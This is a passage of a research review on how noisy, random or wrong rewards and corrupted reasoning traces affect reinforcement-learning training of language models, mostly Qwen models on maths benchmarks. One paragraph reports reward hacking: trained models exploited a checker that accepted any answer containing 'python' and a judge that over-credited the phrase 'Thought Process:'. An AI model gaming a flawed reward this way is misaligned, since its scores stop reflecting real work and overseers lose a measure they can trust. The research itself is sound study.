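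Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction even though their advantages average zero. The proposed cause is clipping, a feature of GRPO that stops an update once it has changed a token's probability by a set proportion, often 20%. If a token has probability 0.9, an upward push can take it to 1 without reaching the limit of 1.08, but a downward push stops at 0.72. For a token with probability 0.1, both limits apply. Clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

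This effect resembles implicit regularisation, but it strengthens the model's existing behaviours rather than correcting overfitting to the training questions. Whether accuracy improves depends on whether those behaviours tend to produce correct answers. In a revised abstract from 2026, Shao and colleagues state that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

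Some of the gain may appear only because the original model's score was reported as too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were too low. In several cases the trained model did worse than the original model did when properly tested, so training may mainly have taught the model to use the expected answer format.

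Memorised test questions are another possible cause. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used this finding as part of its argument and found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on new problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers through which training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

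### Right answers among the wrong ones

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the "wrong" answers that Shao and colleagues had used. In a random sample of 20, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference gave only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the reference answer written in a different form. After a fuller check using language models and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

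They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. Accuracy was lower with only wrong answers than with right answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. In the original experiment, the difference on MATH-500 had been 5 points. When given one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong answers still did better than before training, but no better than a model rewarded only for using the required format. The wrong answers themselves therefore seem to have contributed nothing useful.

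Smaller amounts of noise did less harm but never helped. The average drop in score across five tests grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. Training on wrong answers also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. When it had several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the original model. Its answers were also shorter and less varied. It earned rewards more easily than the model trained on right answers because the wrong answers came from the original model, so training only had to reinforce mistakes it already made.

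Replacing each reference answer with a random whole number did much more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. Coin-toss rewards treat right and wrong answers alike, but with a random reference number, the right answer almost never earns a reward and a wrong one occasionally does. If one answer in a group of 16 matches the random number, its advantage is 3.9, so training strongly reinforces a lucky guess.

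Zhu and Kang also studied human errors, using 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. They found that 372 of the queries were wrong. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. The five models had between 32 billion and 685 billion weights, so large models were harmed too. Training made ten passes over only 600 examples, a setting in which a regulariser could well have helped.

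### Why moderate noise often does little harm

In April 2026, three other groups published experiments on noisy rewards. Two of the groups found that models often lose little accuracy at moderate noise levels. The results are easier to reconcile if we separate random errors by the checker from wrong reference answers.

If a checker flips its verdict at random 40% of the time, independently on each check, it accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. J, the difference between these rates, is then 0.2 on every question, so training still moves the model towards the right answers, though slowly. If instead 40% of the reference answers are wrong and stay wrong, J is 1 on the other 60% of questions, but on a question with a wrong reference the checker rejects every right answer. If the model answers such a question correctly half the time and gives the wrong reference answer 20% of the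 time, the checker accepts 40% of its wrong answers. J is then −0.4, so every pass over that question trains the model towards a mistake.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied fresh errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and tested it on 90 others, using a score close to the percentage of tests passed. In the main experiment, each group of answers had a fixed chance of having all its test results reversed. The average score late in training was within 1 point of the result without noise at noise levels up to 20%, 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. These measurements are imprecise, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

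Reversing every reward in a group does less harm than reversing the rewards of individual answers. At 10% noise, reversing whole groups lowered the best score from 90.0 to 89.1, while reversing individual answers lowered it to 86.4. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of each advantage but not its size. If the chance of reversal is q, the average advantage is 1 − 2q times the clean one, or 60% of it at 20% noise. A group of eight correct answers should have no effect on training, and it still has none when all eight rewards are reversed. But if the checker wrongly rejects one of the eight, that answer has an advantage of −2.6, so training pushes the model away from it.

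One result in these experiments looks a little like regularisation. Llama 3.1 8B peaked at a score of 65.8 with clean rewards but fell to 50.5 by the end of training. With 10% noise it peaked at 65.1 and ended at 54.2. Noise may have slowed the late decline, but there was only one noisy run, and stopping the clean run at its peak would have given a far better final score than adding noise. In another test, on graduate-level science questions and again with one run per setting, the best score was 60.0 with clean rewards, 60.4 with 5% noise and 60.3 with 30%. Plesner and colleagues say that their results do not establish that noise improves generalisation or prevents overfitting.

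In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answers to some of about 2,000 training questions with the model's most common wrong answer to each. These wrong answers stayed the same throughout training. In most settings, performance stayed close to the clean result with up to 30% wrong answers. Qwen models kept most of their gains in maths and science with up to 70%. Llama models, and a Qwen model trained on puzzles about graphs, got worse at 50%.

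The difference seems to depend on what the model learned earlier. Llama's rewards during maths training rose almost equally fast at every noise level, which suggests that it was memorising the answers, right or wrong. Rahman and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. This model improved during reinforcement learning even when 70% of the answers were wrong. It tolerated the noise, as do image classifiers that learn from mostly wrong labels. Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been right, as in the data that Zhu and Kang checked.

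A wrong reference answer can mislead a model only if the model sometimes gives that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* by training a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 800 maths problems. In one version, they replaced some reference answers with text the model would almost never write. In the other, they used wrong answers the model was giving at that point in training. The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests. The model scored 24.8% before training.

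| Share of wrong references | Answers the model never gives | The model's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

When the model never matches a reference, every answer in the group gets a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. Using the model's own mistakes as references is more harmful, and at 90% it left the model worse than before training. In the first column, however, accuracy fell by almost 6 points when the number of usable questions dropped from 720 to 560, but hardly changed as the number dropped further to 80. Variation between runs may explain part of this uneven pattern.

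Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage at a noise level of 50%. A penalty on overconfident predictions, which is an explicit regulariser, raised accuracy from 36.1% to 38.1% for the first kind of error and from 35.5% to 36.6% for the second. Correcting the references worked better, raising accuracy to 44.9% and 41.9%. The correction method replaces a reference with the model's most common answer if that answer stays the same and becomes more frequent during training. If the errors had been a useful regulariser, removing many of them should not have helped so much.

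Errors can be far more damaging if the model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and others in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another study, a language model that served as the judge gave too much credit to phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". An error rate measured before training is a poor predictor of this damage, because a rare error becomes common once the model is rewarded for triggering it.

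The choice of model limits all these conclusions. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. In one of these, by Lv and others, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model in the same study collapsed with rewards reversed on only 30% of questions, although the simple theory predicts only slower learning at that level, since J is still 0.4.

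### Whether random rewards help a model explore

Noise might also help by making the model try answers it would otherwise neglect. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), spurious rewards have played a substantial role in improving exploration in older kinds of reinforcement learning. The paper found the opposite effect in language models, where clipping under random rewards reduced the variety of the model's outputs and made it more confident. Deliberately reducing variety was not enough to improve accuracy, so greater confidence cannot fully explain the gains.

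The same paper proposes that random rewards do less damage to strong models because fewer of the rewarded answers are wrong. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explanation is enough. They used two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more carefully chosen text. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. The problems were synthetic arithmetic questions, so the model could not have memorised the test.

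| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers alone cannot explain the gains. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version already had abilities it did not reliably use, and that random updates sometimes brought them out. They also tried replacing the questions with random tokens. A model that started at 20.5% still reached up to 68.5% if the prompt kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, but never rose above 23% without it.

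The best results are much higher than the averages. In the second row of the table, one run gained 66.5 points and the other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average, so the one run accounts for nearly all of the average gain. Someone who wanted to use random rewards would have to train many copies of the model and test them on questions with known answers to find the good one, and those answers could be used to give correct rewards instead.

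These experiments replace correct rewards with random ones, so they don't directly test whether noise helps exploration. A direct test would add a few random errors to otherwise correct rewards and compare the result with established ways of keeping a model's answers varied. No study up to late 2026 appears to have shown a reliable gain in such a test.

### Training on irrelevant reasoning steps

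Developers often train a model to imitate worked solutions, either before reinforcement learning or instead of it. Each solution contains a series of reasoning steps, called a trace, and a final answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) asked whether the steps have to be right. They trained networks with half a billion weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the cells that a standard search algorithm had examined, and the correct path. To corrupt the data, they swapped the traces between mazes.

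Networks trained on the swapped traces solved about as many mazes as those trained on correct ones, and did better on kinds of maze not in the training data. Networks trained on correct traces often produced an invalid trace followed by a correct path. Later reinforcement learning made both kinds of network more accurate without consistently making their traces more valid.

In each corrupted example, the path was still correct for the maze, and the trace was a real search of a different maze in the usual format. The network could therefore learn the task from the maze and the path alone. Whatever its meaning, the trace may have helped by giving the network extra steps of computation before answering.

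The better results on unfamiliar mazes could reflect regularisation. A network trained on correct traces may learn to rely on its own trace, which is more likely to contain mistakes in an unfamiliar maze. Swapped traces prevent this, much as dropout prevents a network from relying on any single unit. But each maze kept its correct path, so the noise affected only a part of the example that the network could ignore. A comparison with tuned weight decay or dropout on correct traces would show whether swapping adds anything to ordinary regularisers.

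The result also seems to depend on the task. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) repeated the swap with grade-school maths problems and varied the number of arithmetic operations. As the number of operations grew, the accuracy of models trained on swapped traces dropped sharply relative to that of models trained on correct ones. A long calculation needs intermediate results, and a trace from another problem does not supply them.

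In *Shape of Thought* (2025), models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights were trained on stronger models' solutions that all reached a wrong final answer. They sometimes did better on reasoning tasks than models trained on correct solutions written by people. The paper attributes this to the mostly valid steps in many of the flawed solutions and to their style, which was closer to what the model would write itself. Rewriting the human solutions in a more familiar style also improved results, so correct solutions can have the same advantage. As in NEFTune, where noise changed the form of models' answers more than their knowledge, a better score after training on flawed data can come largely from the form of the answers.

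*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) separates the effects of wrong steps and wrong answers more systematically. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which here means training on example solutions.) The study corrupted between 10% and 100% of the training solutions with six types of error, placed in either the first or the last equation. The errors affected only the steps, only the final answer, or both. Including one uncorrupted model for comparison, there were 361 versions. As the paper's title indicates, later reinforcement learning restored the models' reasoning. The damage from corrupted solutions can therefore be repaired, but this gives no reason to prefer them to correct ones.
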